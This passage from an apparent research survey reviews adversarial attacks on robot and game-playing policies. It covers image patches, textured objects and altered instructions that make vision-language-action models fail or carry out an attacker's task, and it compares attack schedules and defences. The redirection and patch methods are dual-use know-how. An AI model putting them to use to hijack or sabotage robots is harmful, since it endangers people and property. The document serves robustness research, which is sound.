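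| Simulated body | No attack | Largest action change at each step | Estimate of future reward | Adversary trained on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

In all four cases, Robust Sarsa, which uses an estimate of future reward, does more harm than the per-step attack, and the trained adversary does the most. Under Robust Sarsa, Ant and HalfCheetah stopped moving. The trained adversary made them move backwards, which earns a negative reward. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the figures for Robust Sarsa and the trained adversary are the best from several settings. The agents received 11 to 111 numbers describing the body's position and motion instead of camera images.

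The 2020 paper does contain one guarantee that connects single steps to whole episodes. If no permitted alteration changes the agent's action probabilities by more than a certain amount in any state, the lost reward is at most a constant times that amount. The constant is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest possible reward per step. For γ = 0.99, that is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1% in every state. For a policy that outputs one exact action, even a tiny change of action counts as a 100% change, and the εT² bound has the same weakness.

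The difference between the two settings also matters for defence. Training on attacked images makes classifiers more robust. When Zhang and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on attacked observations, the training was unstable in most environments or gave little protection against strong attacks.

### Three patch attacks on OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues report both per-step errors and failure rates for adversarial patches on a robot policy. They compute each patch on recorded images, with one of three objectives:

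- The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes the chosen action components towards whichever end of their range is farther from the correct value.
- The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) turns the hand's displacement away from the correct direction.
- The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) pushes the chosen components towards a fixed value, which is zero in the main experiments.

As a baseline, they use an objective from classifier attacks that only makes the correct bin less likely. They call it the Untargeted Manipulation Attack (UMA).

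Their per-step measure, Normalized Action Discrepancy, divides the distance between the policy's output and the correct value by the largest possible distance, then averages the result over the attacked components. If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, the farthest possible output is −1, which is 1.3 away. An output of −0.35 is 0.65 away, so the discrepancy is 50%.

The next table compares attacks on the same three components, those for the hand's displacement. Wang and colleagues computed one set of patches from LIBERO recordings. They computed the other with the original OpenVLA model from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. They tested both sets on OpenVLA policies in the LIBERO simulator. The failure rates are averages over four suites.

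| Attack | Discrepancy, LIBERO patches | Failures, LIBERO patches | Discrepancy, BridgeData patches | Failures, BridgeData patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| UPA | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |

Without a patch, 23.5% of episodes failed, and with a patch of random noise, 28.3% did. On LIBERO-Long, 46.3% failed even without a patch, so an attack can add fewer failures there.

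UADA has the largest discrepancy and the most failures in both sets. Of the other two attacks, UPA causes a larger discrepancy than the classifier baseline, but its failure rate is about 10 percentage points lower with the LIBERO patches and 8 points lower with the BridgeData patches. The movements under UPA were chaotic and irregular, and its failure rate may be lower because errors in different directions partly cancel.

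Comparing the two sets of patches is even less reliable. The BridgeData patches have larger discrepancies for every attack, yet none of them causes more failures. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger discrepancies to the greater variety of the real recordings. If so, the discrepancies were measured on recorded images and the failure rates in simulated episodes, so the two columns come from different frames.

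How often TMA makes episodes fail also depends on what the task needs. With patches computed from LIBERO recordings, holding any single displacement component at zero caused more than 99% of episodes to fail. Holding the rotation about one horizontal axis at zero caused 67.6% to fail, and only 37.4% in the suite where the robot handles different objects. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks hardly need this rotation. In those tasks the policy's output is wrong, but the error barely affects the outcome.

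They also tested a printed UADA patch on a real UR10e arm in 100 trials with three kinds of task. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of the trials, compared with 100% in simulation.

### Attacks fitted to the robot's own runs

Wang and colleagues compute their patches on recorded images of a robot following a normal path. Once the patch takes effect, the robot leaves that path, and the recordings no longer match the camera's view. This matters little if the attacker only wants the robot to fail, since many different errors can cause failure. It matters more if the attacker wants the robot to complete a different task, which takes a long sequence of suitable actions.

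*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a robot do the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, the user might ask the robot to place an object while the attacker wants it to turn on the stove. Earlier attacks of this type record the robot doing the attacker's task correctly, then adjust a patch, or one fixed pattern over the whole image, until the policy outputs the recorded actions despite the user's instruction. In one example scene, three perturbations made this way matched the recorded actions more closely than the paper's method, TRACO, but when the robot acted on the policy's outputs, they failed and TRACO succeeded.

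TRACO alternates between running the robot and adjusting the perturbation. After each run, it gives the frozen policy the attacker's instruction and clean images from the states the robot reached. The policy's outputs become the new targets, so the targets fit those states. A second component concentrates on the point where progress towards the attacker's task stalls. It also keeps the earlier steps in the objective, because improving the placing stage is useless if it spoils the grasp.

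On LIBERO, Ye and colleagues compared TRACO with an attack on recorded images across five VLA policies. With whole-image patterns, the robot completed the attacker's task at an average rate of 85.2% under TRACO and 46.9% under the attack on recorded images. In room layouts that they had not used to build the attack, the rates were 75.9% and 43.2%. TRACO needed less computing time, so its higher rates did not come from using more of it.

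For adversarial patches, the gain was much smaller, from 46.6% to 53.5%, and the rate for one of the five policies fell from 23.6% to 19.2%. On a real arm with a printed patch, TRACO succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the attack on recorded images succeeded in 4 of 15. With so few trials, chance could easily explain the difference.

Ye and colleagues also measured the effect of each component on one of the policies, using whole-image patterns. With fixed targets, the attack's success rate was 43.6%. Refreshing the targets raised it to 58.4%, and adding the focus on stalled progress raised it to 89.2%. For patches on the same policy, the corresponding rates were 50.4%, 64.8% and 69.6%.

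The method resembles DAgger, but it uses only the states from the latest round. In a version without the focus on stalled progress, success fell from 58.4% to 36.4% when Ye and colleagues also kept the states from earlier rounds. They suggest that the current perturbation may no longer lead to the states that earlier perturbations reached.

TRACO also depends on the policy's ability to continue from unusual states. If the policy cannot get from a bad position to the attacker's goal even with clean images and the attacker's instruction, its outputs are poor targets. Ye and colleagues estimate progress from the position of the hand, which does not show whether the gripper is holding the object.

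A written instruction raises the same problem, because the policy receives it again at every query. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for slightly altered instructions that still read like the original command but lead the robot to do something else. In one example, the robot is told to put a bowl on the stove, with one extra letter in "stove", and it puts the bowl on a plate.

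They justify testing instructions on whole runs with a bound that has the same form as the equation in the worked example. Let δₖ be the distance, at query k, between the attacked run and a reference run that completes the attacker's task. Let εₖ be the difference between the attacked action and the action that the reference controller would take in the same state. Then

δₖ₊₁ ≤ αδₖ + Lεₖ,

where L limits how far an action error can move the state, and α limits how much the loop can enlarge an existing distance from one query to the next. If the two runs start together, the distance after K queries is at most L Σ α^(K−1−k) εₖ, summed over k from 0 to K − 1. As with λ, a value of α above 1 gives early errors the most weight. If the sum is small enough, the robot is certain to complete the attacker's task. A large sum does not rule this out, since the bound covers the worst case. The errors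 εₖ refer to states that the robot reaches under the altered instruction, so recordings of normal runs cannot supply them.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues run the robot with candidate instructions and compare its actions with those it would take in the same states under the attacker's real instruction. An attack succeeds only if the robot completes the attacker's task and fails the user's. Across nine VLA policies on LIBERO, the search found a successful instruction for 82.8% to 97.5% of the episodes they counted. The average change to the instruction was 3.4 characters.

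These rates include only episodes in which the policy could complete both tasks when asked directly. The search is run separately on each episode, so the rates do not measure how well a single instruction would work across episodes. The main results lack a comparison with a search on recorded images, so they do not show how much the runs themselves contributed. TRACO includes that comparison and provides better evidence on this point. The search also assumes that the attacker can query the policy freely.

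When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced each instruction for π₀.₅ with the nearest one from a list of known tasks, the text attack's success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.1% to 7.4%, and the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success rate. Spelling correction alone reduced the attack's success rate to 31.8%. A similar filter for camera images would be much harder to build, because there is no short list of valid images.

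## Perturbing every frame of an episode

Most of the failure rates in the previous section come from full exposure, in which every image the policy receives carries the adversarial input. It is the standard test because researchers don't have to choose when to attack, and because a policy that withstands it will usually withstand a shorter attack of the same kind. The attacker still has to choose between using one alteration for the whole episode and making a new one for each image.

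### One fixed perturbation or a new one for each query

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, compared the two on diffusion policies. These policies turn random numbers into actions over a series of steps, and at each step a network uses the camera images to estimate the remaining noise. The attack adds noise to a good action sequence, then changes the image pixels until the network estimates that noise badly. It took 1.3 to 1.8 seconds per query because it involves only one step, compared with about 70 seconds for an attack that works back through all of them.

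The untargeted version only makes the estimate wrong. The targeted version makes the network favour the output in which every action number is 1 on the normalised scale, so the hand keeps moving the same way. Chen and colleagues tested both versions with a fixed pattern computed from the training images and with a perturbation recomputed for every query. No pixel changed by more than 3% of the brightness range. The table gives percentage success rates over 50 episodes for policies trained on demonstrations by skilled operators.

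| Task | No attack | Random noise | Fixed, untargeted | Fixed, targeted | Recomputed, untargeted | Recomputed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 100 | 80 | 94 | 62 | 2 |
| Can | 92 | 88 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Square | 92 | 82 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recomputing the perturbation makes the attack stronger, but in the two harder tasks there is little room for improvement over the fixed pattern. The difference is larger in the lift task, where the targeted version does far more harm than the untargeted one when both are recomputed. That fits the worked example, where errors in one direction add up. However, the target also sets the gripper command to a fixed value, which alone could prevent a grasp.

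These experiments took place in simulation. At 20 actions a second, a real arm would carry out 26 actions in 1.3 seconds.

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of behavioural-cloning policy using only fixed patterns, applied to both camera views with about twice the pixel limit. In the can task, four of the five policies succeeded in 76% to 97% of episodes without an attack and in at most 5% with one. The fifth almost never succeeded even without an attack. In the lift task, which tolerates larger errors, a diffusion policy still succeeded in 47% of attacked episodes, though its results varied widely between random seeds. Random noise of the same size barely affected the diffusion policy in any task.

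Kalra and colleagues suggest that a fixed pattern shifts a diffusion policy's actions consistently because it enters every denoising step in the same way. They did not measure this, but the section on recovery includes measurements of how consistent action deviations are.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, repeated the comparison on a physical surgical robot. The robot either moved foam from a soft model of tissue into a container or pushed a needle through such a model. They attacked three policies: a diffusion policy, π₀ and ACT, a smaller network that predicts action chunks. Without an attack, the policies succeeded in 5 to 9 of 10 trials, depending on the policy and the task. Under disruptive attacks, which push the actions as far as possible from the clean ones, they succeeded in 0 to 6 of 10 trials with a fixed pattern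 and in none with a perturbation recomputed for each image. Under steering attacks, which push the actions in a chosen direction, ACT still moved the foam in 8 of 10 trials with the fixed pattern and in 2 of 10 with the recomputed one.

Recomputing the perturbation took about 0.1 seconds per image for ACT and 3 to 5 seconds for the other two policies, which visibly slowed the video. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a small network to produce a new perturbation in 4 to 18 milliseconds. It also reduced every success rate to zero in the disruptive attacks, and in the steering attacks only ACT succeeded, in one of ten trials with the foam. However, the network's perturbations were not held to the same pixel limit. They resembled changes in lighting, and most altered the image more than the other attacks did.

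*Off the Rails* (2026), a study of driving planners, generally found that recomputing the perturbation for each frame did more harm than reusing a single fixed one. For one planner, however, the fixed perturbation did slightly more harm, which the study attributes to a direction in the planner's internal features that works across many frames.

### The EDPA patch on one camera and on two

A fixed patch also looks much the same in every query. EDPA, a patch that Xu and colleagues designed to disrupt visual embeddings, made OpenVLA fail every episode in all four LIBERO suites. On average, 25.3% of episodes failed without a patch and 46.7% failed with a patch of random noise, so some of the failures come from having an unfamiliar square in the image.

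Xu and colleagues then retrained only the visual encoder, using images with EDPA patches, including unfinished patches from each stage of the optimisation. They restarted the patch from noise every 1,000 rounds. The encoder learned to give a patched image the same embeddings that the original encoder gave the clean one. The table shows failure rates in percent.

| Suite | Original, no patch | Original, EDPA | Retrained, no patch | Retrained, EDPA |
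|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 | 100 | 17.9 | 39.4 |
| Object | 12.0 | 100 | 17.3 | 58.6 |
| Goal | 26.9 | 100 | 22.8 | 73.9 |
| Long | 48.1 | 100 | 49.0 | 91.2 |

Retraining reduced the average failure rate under EDPA to 65.8%, and the random patch no longer made a difference. Retraining also lowered the failure rate under two patches not used in training, from 97.4% to 78.3% for UADA and from 97.4% to 61.4% for UPA. An attacker who computed a new patch against the retrained encoder might cause more failures.

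The benefit of retraining shrinks from Spatial to Long. The patch lowers the retrained policy's success rate by about a quarter in Spatial (from 82.1% to 60.6%), about half in Object, two thirds in Goal and five sixths in Long.

For OpenVLA-OFT and π₀, which also use the wrist camera, Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch because they could not work out how a single sticker would look from both cameras during a run. The patches raised the average failure rate from 2.8% to 64.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.7% to 46.1% for π₀. With random patches, the failure rates were 14.3% and 19.4%, respectively.

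Both policies withstand the patch better than OpenVLA, but the second camera may not be the reason, since the models also differ in design and training. Xu and colleagues note that the patches look somewhat like robot arms, and suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in every main-camera image. π₀ was trained on wrist images from the start, whereas OpenVLA-OFT started from an encoder trained without them. The attack's settings may also work better against some policies than others, as the section on action chunks discusses.

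### A patch built from the first frames

Xu and colleagues compute their patches from a large set of recordings. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind UADA and UPA, let the attacker see only the first K frames of an episode, with K between 10 and 40. The attacker builds one patch from those frames and leaves it in place for all later ones. The step limits are 220 for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, so the patch is present for most of a full-length episode. EDPA's losses after retraining rise in the same order as these limits. Longer episodes give small errors more time to add up, but the tasks differ too.

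The attack finds the part of the most recent frame that the policy attends to most when it processes the instruction, and places a 42-by-42-pixel patch there. It then adjusts the patch's pixels to shift the policy's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the path of the hand.

Curvature measures how sharply a path bends. For a path r(t) it is ‖r′ × r″‖ / ‖r′‖³, which is zero on a straight line and 1/R on a circle of radius R. The attack extends the hand's path so far in 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each extended path, and picks the direction that most increases the maximum curvature. It then optimises the patch so that the policy's actions on the frames already seen point in that direction.

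Wang and colleagues (2026) chose curvature because normal robot motion tends to be smooth, so a sharp bend is a sign of disrupted control. Curvature also requires little information. After 30 frames, the attacker has no later path to measure a deviation from, but can calculate how sharply a given turn would bend the path already seen. They describe curvature as a proxy for irregular motion, not a measure of task failure.

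With K = 30, the attack made OpenVLA fail 73.8% of episodes in Spatial, 90.7% in Object, 72.8% in Goal and 86.6% in Long. UADA, UPA and TMA, restricted to the same frames and the same number of optimisation rounds, reached failure rates of 44% to 64%. Removing the curvature term lowered the attack's average failure rate from 81.0% to 67.0%, and removing the attention term instead lowered it to 64.2%. Both terms contribute, but the test does not show whether a sharp turn does more harm than a steady push in any other direction.

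The failure rates are supposed to include every failed episode, yet UADA with K = 10 has a rate of only 12.0% in Long. Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails 48.1% of Long episodes without a patch. Either the set-ups differ a good deal or the rates count something narrower than all failed episodes.

The timing is also optimistic, because computing the patch took 47 to 53 seconds on a fast processor, while 520 steps at 20 steps a second take only 26 seconds. A real attacker would have to use frames from an earlier run of the same task. In tests on a real arm, with an 18 cm printed patch facing a fixed overhead camera, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another, over 50 trials each. The tests did not compare the patch with an ordinary printed picture.

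### A textured sphere on the table

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a sphere with a 3 cm radius and an adversarial surface texture in the scene instead of a flat patch. They tested it on π₀ and RDT, another large VLA policy, with a two-armed robot in the RoboTwin simulator. The robot has one overhead camera and one on each wrist, and the sphere lay at a random spot where at least two cameras could see it.

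The attack needs no access to the policy's internals. It runs the robot with a texture changed slightly in one direction and then in the opposite one, compares the results and adjusts the texture. The objective rewards failed tasks, distance from the clean path and reversals in the direction of motion. The attack took about a week of computation.

The next table shows averages over the 13 tasks. The easy setting has a clean tabletop, and the hard setting adds varied lighting and materials and irrelevant objects. Path deviation is the mean distance between the hand's positions at the same step of the attacked and unattacked runs, divided by the straight-line distance from start to end of the unattacked run.

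| Policy and setting | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Drop in points | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 0.19 |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 0.25 |
| π₀, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 0.24 |
| π₀, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 0.27 |

If the clean run ends 40 cm from its starting point, a deviation of 0.25 means the hand is on average 10 cm from its clean position. Some of that distance can come from delay, because the measure compares positions at the same step, so a hand that follows the right path two seconds late still has a nonzero deviation. If the clean run is a straight line at constant speed, a hand that never moves has a deviation of 0.5, so values of 0.19 to 0.27 do not imply that the robot went far off course.

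Yang and colleagues say that these deviations occur even in partly successful attempts. But the figures average all runs, and many runs in the easy setting succeeded, so successful runs could typically deviate less.

Removing parts of the objective shows more clearly that a texture can move the hand further off its path yet reduce success less. For RDT in the easy setting, a texture optimised only to cause failure lowered success by 14.8 points, with a deviation of 0.08. A texture optimised only for distance from the clean path doubled the deviation to 0.16 but lowered success by 11.4 points.

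The study did not test a plain sphere, so some of the drop may come from simply having an unexpected object on the table. Chen and colleagues included a control of this kind, a patch of random noise, when they put patches on a simulated table. In the tool-hanging task, the success rate of one of their diffusion policies fell from 86% to 12% with the noise patch and to 2% with the optimised patch.

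As the arms move, a sphere on the table leaves the wrist cameras' view and comes back, so it does not perturb every frame from those cameras. Yang and colleagues think this is why a 5 cm sphere did less harm than a 3 cm one. When only one camera could see the sphere, RDT's drop in the easy setting was 15.8 points instead of 32.3.

On a physical robot with a printed version of the sphere, the success rate over five tasks fell by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 points for π₀.

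### What "erratic" motion looks like

Yang and colleagues write that the sphere causes "erratic oscillations", and the 2024 team describe the motion under UPA as chaotic. Both descriptions suggest jitter, but jitter alone moves the hand very little because its errors cancel. A steady drift looks smooth and takes the hand much farther off course.

The evidence for jitter is fairly limited. Yang and colleagues' objective rewards reversals of direction, but they do not report how often the attacked hand reversed. A texture optimised only for reversals lowered RDT's success by 8.2 points in the easy setting, the smallest drop of the three single-term versions.

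Jin and colleagues saw ACT and π₀ overshoot early, with the gripper suddenly moving far beyond the intended point. The diffusion policy moved smoothly while its errors added up, until it missed the foam or held the needle at a poor angle. Nine students watched recordings of attacked runs, which deviated from a clean run by an average of 11.7 mm with the fixed pattern and 43.4 mm with the trained network. The students took 6.3 and 5.2 seconds, respectively, to notice that something was wrong.

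*FreezeVLA* (2025) alters the camera image to try to make the policy output a stop signal regardless of the instruction, so that the arm stays still until the episode times out.

With the prefix patch, the policy's chosen direction at the first patched frame in LIBERO-Long mostly differed from the clean one by 30° to 60°. The robot briefly tried to recover, then oscillated, overshot and took detours. In the longer tasks it often ran out of time. Under UPA, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw only brief deviations, from which the robot typically recovered. Their account of the paths relies largely on example runs.

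They measured delay with a score. A failed episode scores 1, and a successful episode scores the fraction of its spare steps that the attack used up. If the clean run takes 100 steps of a 220-step budget and the attacked run takes 160, the score is 60/121, or about 0.5. With K = 30, the average score was 89.3% and the average failure rate was 81.0%, which implies that the successful episodes lost roughly 43% of their spare steps. Wandering therefore also delayed robots that finished the task, and a smaller step budget would have turned some of those successes into failures.

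The motion under full exposure thus depends on what the attacker optimised and on the policy, and a failure rate hides the difference.

### The current frame or the state already reached

Full exposure also cannot separate two causes of a wrong action. Write sₜ for the state at step t of a clean run, s′ₜ for the state at the same step of an attacked run, and A for the alteration of the image. The difference between the two actions splits into two parts:

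π(A(R(s′ₜ))) − π(R(sₜ)) = [π(A(R(s′ₜ))) − π(R(s′ₜ))] + [π(R(s′ₜ)) − π(R(sₜ))].

The first bracket is the action deviation, the effect of the current altered image. The second is the effect of being in a different state from the clean run, and it includes useful corrections. For example, if the hand is too far left, a good policy moves it right. Under full exposure, every action the robot carries out combines both effects, so its path does not show what it would have done with a clean image.

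At the first attacked frame, the two runs are in the same state, so the second bracket is zero. The 30° to 60° change of direction under the prefix patch therefore comes from the image alone. From the next frame on, a comparison with the clean run mixes the effect of the image with the effect of the changed state. A researcher can still measure the first bracket by giving the policy a clean image of the current state without executing the action it returns. This extra query does not show whether the robot could still finish the task from that state.

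Two attacked episodes of the can task could fail in different ways. In one, the patch keeps the hand hovering above the can for all 400 steps, and the can stays upright. The policy could probably have finished the job if the patch had disappeared at step 300. In the other, a finger tips the can over at step 40, after which the patch may have no further effect on the outcome. Under full exposure, each counts as one failed episode. When every episode fails, as with EDPA on the original OpenVLA, the failure rate doesn't show how many failures were of each type.

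## Perturbing only some frames: when, how often and for how long

When an attacker alters only some frames, the current image adds no error on the clean ones. Any remaining error in the action comes from earlier attacked frames, either through the changed scene or, in some policies, through memory. Attacking only some frames therefore reveals some of the carried-over error that attacking every frame hides. It is also more realistic for perturbations computed separately for each frame, because computing one often takes longer than a frame lasts.

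### Timed attacks on game-playing agents

In the video game Pong, an agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away. In their example, altering the image at step 25 had no effect on the score. At step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, one altered image made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

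An episode of T steps allows 2^T different schedules, since the attacker can alter each image or leave it alone. Lin and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a choice of schedule and pixel changes that makes the total reward as small as possible with at most Γ altered images. An exact solution is impractical because each altered image changes the later ones, so they use a rule of thumb. The agent assigns each possible move a probability π(s, a), and the attacker alters the image only if

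c(s) = maxₐ π(s, a) − minₐ π(s, a)

reaches a threshold β. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02, c is 0.88 and an attack is likely to pay off. If the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.31, c is only 0.04 and the attacker waits. On the chosen steps, the attacker alters the image so that the agent makes the move it rates lowest.

Lin and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on five Atari games, with agents trained by two different methods. On average, altering 25% of the images lowered the score as much as altering all of them. They did not compare this with altering a random 25% of the images, so it is unclear how much the timing mattered.

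The rule measures how strongly the agent prefers a move, which can differ from how much harm a wrong move would do. A robot policy may strongly prefer one displacement in open space, where an error is harmless. The rule also needs a finite list of actions, which OpenVLA has but π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT do not. For those two policies, the failure score of Ciftci and colleagues, which estimates how much a small change in the action raises the chance of failure, is a closer counterpart.

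### Six schedules for agents with memory

In the ARB4WM benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared fixed attack schedules, which do not depend on what is happening in the scene. They attacked Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, four agents that learned to represent images in different ways but choose actions in the same way and carry memory from step to step. The attacker altered every frame, only the frames in the first or second half of the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame.

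Each perturbation served one of five objectives, which the attacker pursued with either one large pixel adjustment or ten small ones:

- move the agent's action probabilities away from the clean ones,
- make its choice of action more random,
- lower its estimate of future reward,
- push its memory away from the clean memory,
- make the current image contradict what the memory predicts (the dynamics-consistency objective).

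The score is the normalised area under the return curve, or nAUC. For each attack, Zhang and colleagues measure the agent's reward at several pixel limits and plot reward against limit. They divide the area under this curve by the product of the width of the range of limits and 1,000, the highest possible reward in an episode of the DeepMind Control Suite. The comparison of schedules uses limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.04 is about 10 of the usual 255 levels.

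Suppose an agent earns 940 on clean images and 600, 400 and 300 at the other three limits. The area is 0.04 × (770 + 500 + 350) = 64.8, where each number in brackets is the average of the rewards at two neighbouring limits. Dividing by 0.12 × 1,000 gives a score of 0.54. If no attack affected the agent, it would score 0.94. If its reward dropped to zero at all three limits above 0, it would still score 0.16, because the curve includes the clean result.

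The table gives the scores for the dynamics-consistency objective, averaged over four Control Suite tasks. The last column shows Dreamer's scores under random noise. Higher scores mean less damage.

| Attacked frames | Dreamer | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-Pro | Dreamer, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | 0.607 | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.911 |
| First half | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.917 |
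| Second half | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.942 |
| Every 2nd | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.921 |
| Every 4th | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.966 |
| Every 6th | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.966 |

Three of the schedules attack half of the frames, either the first half, the second half or alternate frames. For all four agents, attacking the first half does the most harm. Attacking alternate frames does somewhat more harm than attacking the second half, except with Dreamer, where the harm is about the same.

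Attacking fewer frames reduces the damage more than proportionally. If Dreamer would score about 0.97 on these tasks without an attack, just above the highest score in the table, then attacking every frame lowers its score by 0.385. Attacking every second frame causes 43% of that drop, every fourth frame 5% and every sixth frame 2%. Proportional damage would give 50%, 25% and 17%.

The dynamics-consistency objective is fairly mild. It was the strongest of the five objectives in only 4 of the benchmark's 80 combinations of agent and task, while lowering the estimate of future reward was the strongest in 32. When the attacker lowered that estimate, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 with every frame altered and 0.890 with every fourth frame altered, so a sparse attack can still do noticeable harm.

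Zhang and colleagues report results for the partial schedules only on the four Control Suite tasks, not on the MetaWorld robot-arm tasks. A Control Suite agent that recovers from an attack still collects the remaining reward. In a manipulation task that the policy either completes or fails, attacking a few frames just before a grasp could decide the result, but a fixed schedule attacks those frames only by chance.

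### A wrong estimate in memory

The agents' memory has two parts. One, h, is a running summary of the past, and the other, z, is an estimate of the present situation. A control step works as follows:

1. From the previous h, z and action, the agent computes the new h and predicts the new z.
2. It combines this prediction with the new image to obtain z.
3. It chooses an action from h and z.

An altered image at step 40 distorts z in the second part of that step. At step 41 the image may be clean, but the agent computes h and its prediction from the distorted z, so it interprets the clean image using a wrong prediction. It may then choose a wrong action even if the scene has not changed.

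A simplified calculation with illustrative numbers shows how long the error from one altered image can last. Suppose an agent estimates a target's position, and each new image moves the estimate 30% of the way to the position shown in that image. One altered image shows the target 10 cm too far left, so the estimate shifts by 3 cm. The next clean image reduces the error to 2.1 cm, the one after it to 1.5 cm, and after six clean images about 0.35 cm is left. If the attacker alters every image in this way, the error approaches the full 10 cm. If every second image is altered, the average error is 5 cm, and if every sixth is altered, it is 1.7 cm.

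In this example, the average error is proportional to the share of altered images, but the measured damage falls faster than that share. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean images bring the memory back to a correct estimate if they arrive often enough. The scores would also fit if the tasks tolerate small errors, so that an estimate 2 cm off barely reduces the reward.

They also give an approximate formula for the change in the agent's output at step t:

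Δuₜ ≈ Σ J_H (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₖ₊₁) Bₖ J_E δₖ, summed over the steps k up to t.

Reading from the right, δₖ is the pixel change at step k, J_E describes how the image encoder responds to it, and Bₖ describes how the memory responds to the encoder's output. Each A describes how the memory at one step depends on the memory at the previous step, and J_H describes how the output depends on the memory. If the A's shrink differences, the effect of old perturbations fades. If they enlarge differences, the effect of one altered frame can grow over time. The A's play the same role as λ in the earlier worked example, but they act on the memory instead of the position of the hand.

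The formula covers only the memory and leaves out errors that reach later actions through the scene.

### Memory, the scene or the time left

Zhang and colleagues take the greater harm from first-half attacks as evidence that the memory stores early errors and passes them on after the attack stops. This is plausible, but the difference between the two halves could have several other explanations.

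An attack in the first half also leaves the body in a worse physical state. A simulated walker that has fallen over by step 500 has to get up again, however good its memory is. Any after-effects can also reduce reward over the remaining 500 steps, whereas a second-half attack leaves no time for after-effects because the episode ends with it. Zhang and colleagues mention this shorter remaining time. The halves also differ in what the agent has to do. In a task such as swinging up a pole, an early attack can keep the agent from ever reaching the balanced position, while a late one hits an agent that is already there.

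Their own results allow a rough check of whether corrupted memory is the main reason for the difference between the halves. If it were, the two of the five objectives that target the memory directly, memory and dynamics consistency, might be expected to show the largest gaps. The table gives the score for each half and the gap between them for two agents.

| Objective | R2-Dreamer, first half | R2-Dreamer, second half | Gap | Dreamer-InfoNCE, first half | Dreamer-InfoNCE, second half | Gap |
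|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 0.692 | 0.749 | 0.057 | 0.629 | 0.755 | 0.126 |
| Randomness of action | 0.707 | 0.820 | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.791 | 0.182 |
| Estimate of future reward | 0.678 | 0.737 | 0.059 | 0.616 | 0.703 | 0.087 |
| Memory | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.056 | 0.646 | 0.772 | 0.126 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.763 | 0.826 | 0.063 | 0.686 | 0.803 | 0.117 |
| Random noise | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.001 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.023 |

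The objective that makes the agent's actions more random has by far the largest gap, while the two objectives aimed at memory have gaps of ordinary size. This gives the memory explanation no particular support, but memory could still play a role, since every altered image passes through it whatever the attacker's objective.

A direct test would replace the attacked agent's memory at step 500 to see whether the memory or the scene causes the later loss of reward. During the attacked half, a second copy of the agent would receive clean images of the same run and the actions that the attacked agent took. At step 500, the attacked agent would continue with the copy's memory, while the scene stayed as the attack left it. If the agent then earned as much reward as an unattacked one, the memory would have been the cause. If its reward stayed low, the cause would be the scene.

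Erasing the memory would be a cruder test, because it would also remove correct information. ARB4WM includes neither test. It sets the memory at the start of the episode and then updates it at every step. Reporting the reward from steps 501 to 1,000 separately would also help, because it would at least show how much of the loss came after the attack.

Wu and colleagues raise a different objection to half-episode attacks on world-model agents. These experiments lack a comparison with ordinary errors of the same size, so poor recovery may reflect the length and size of the disturbance rather than anything specific to adversarial images. Their own experiments, covered in the section on recovery, include such comparisons and show that recovery falls as the attack lasts longer.

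Many robot policies have no memory of this kind. OpenVLA computes each action from the current image and the instruction, so once the image is clean, earlier errors can affect later actions only through the changes they made to the scene.

### Fixed and adaptive schedules for robot arms

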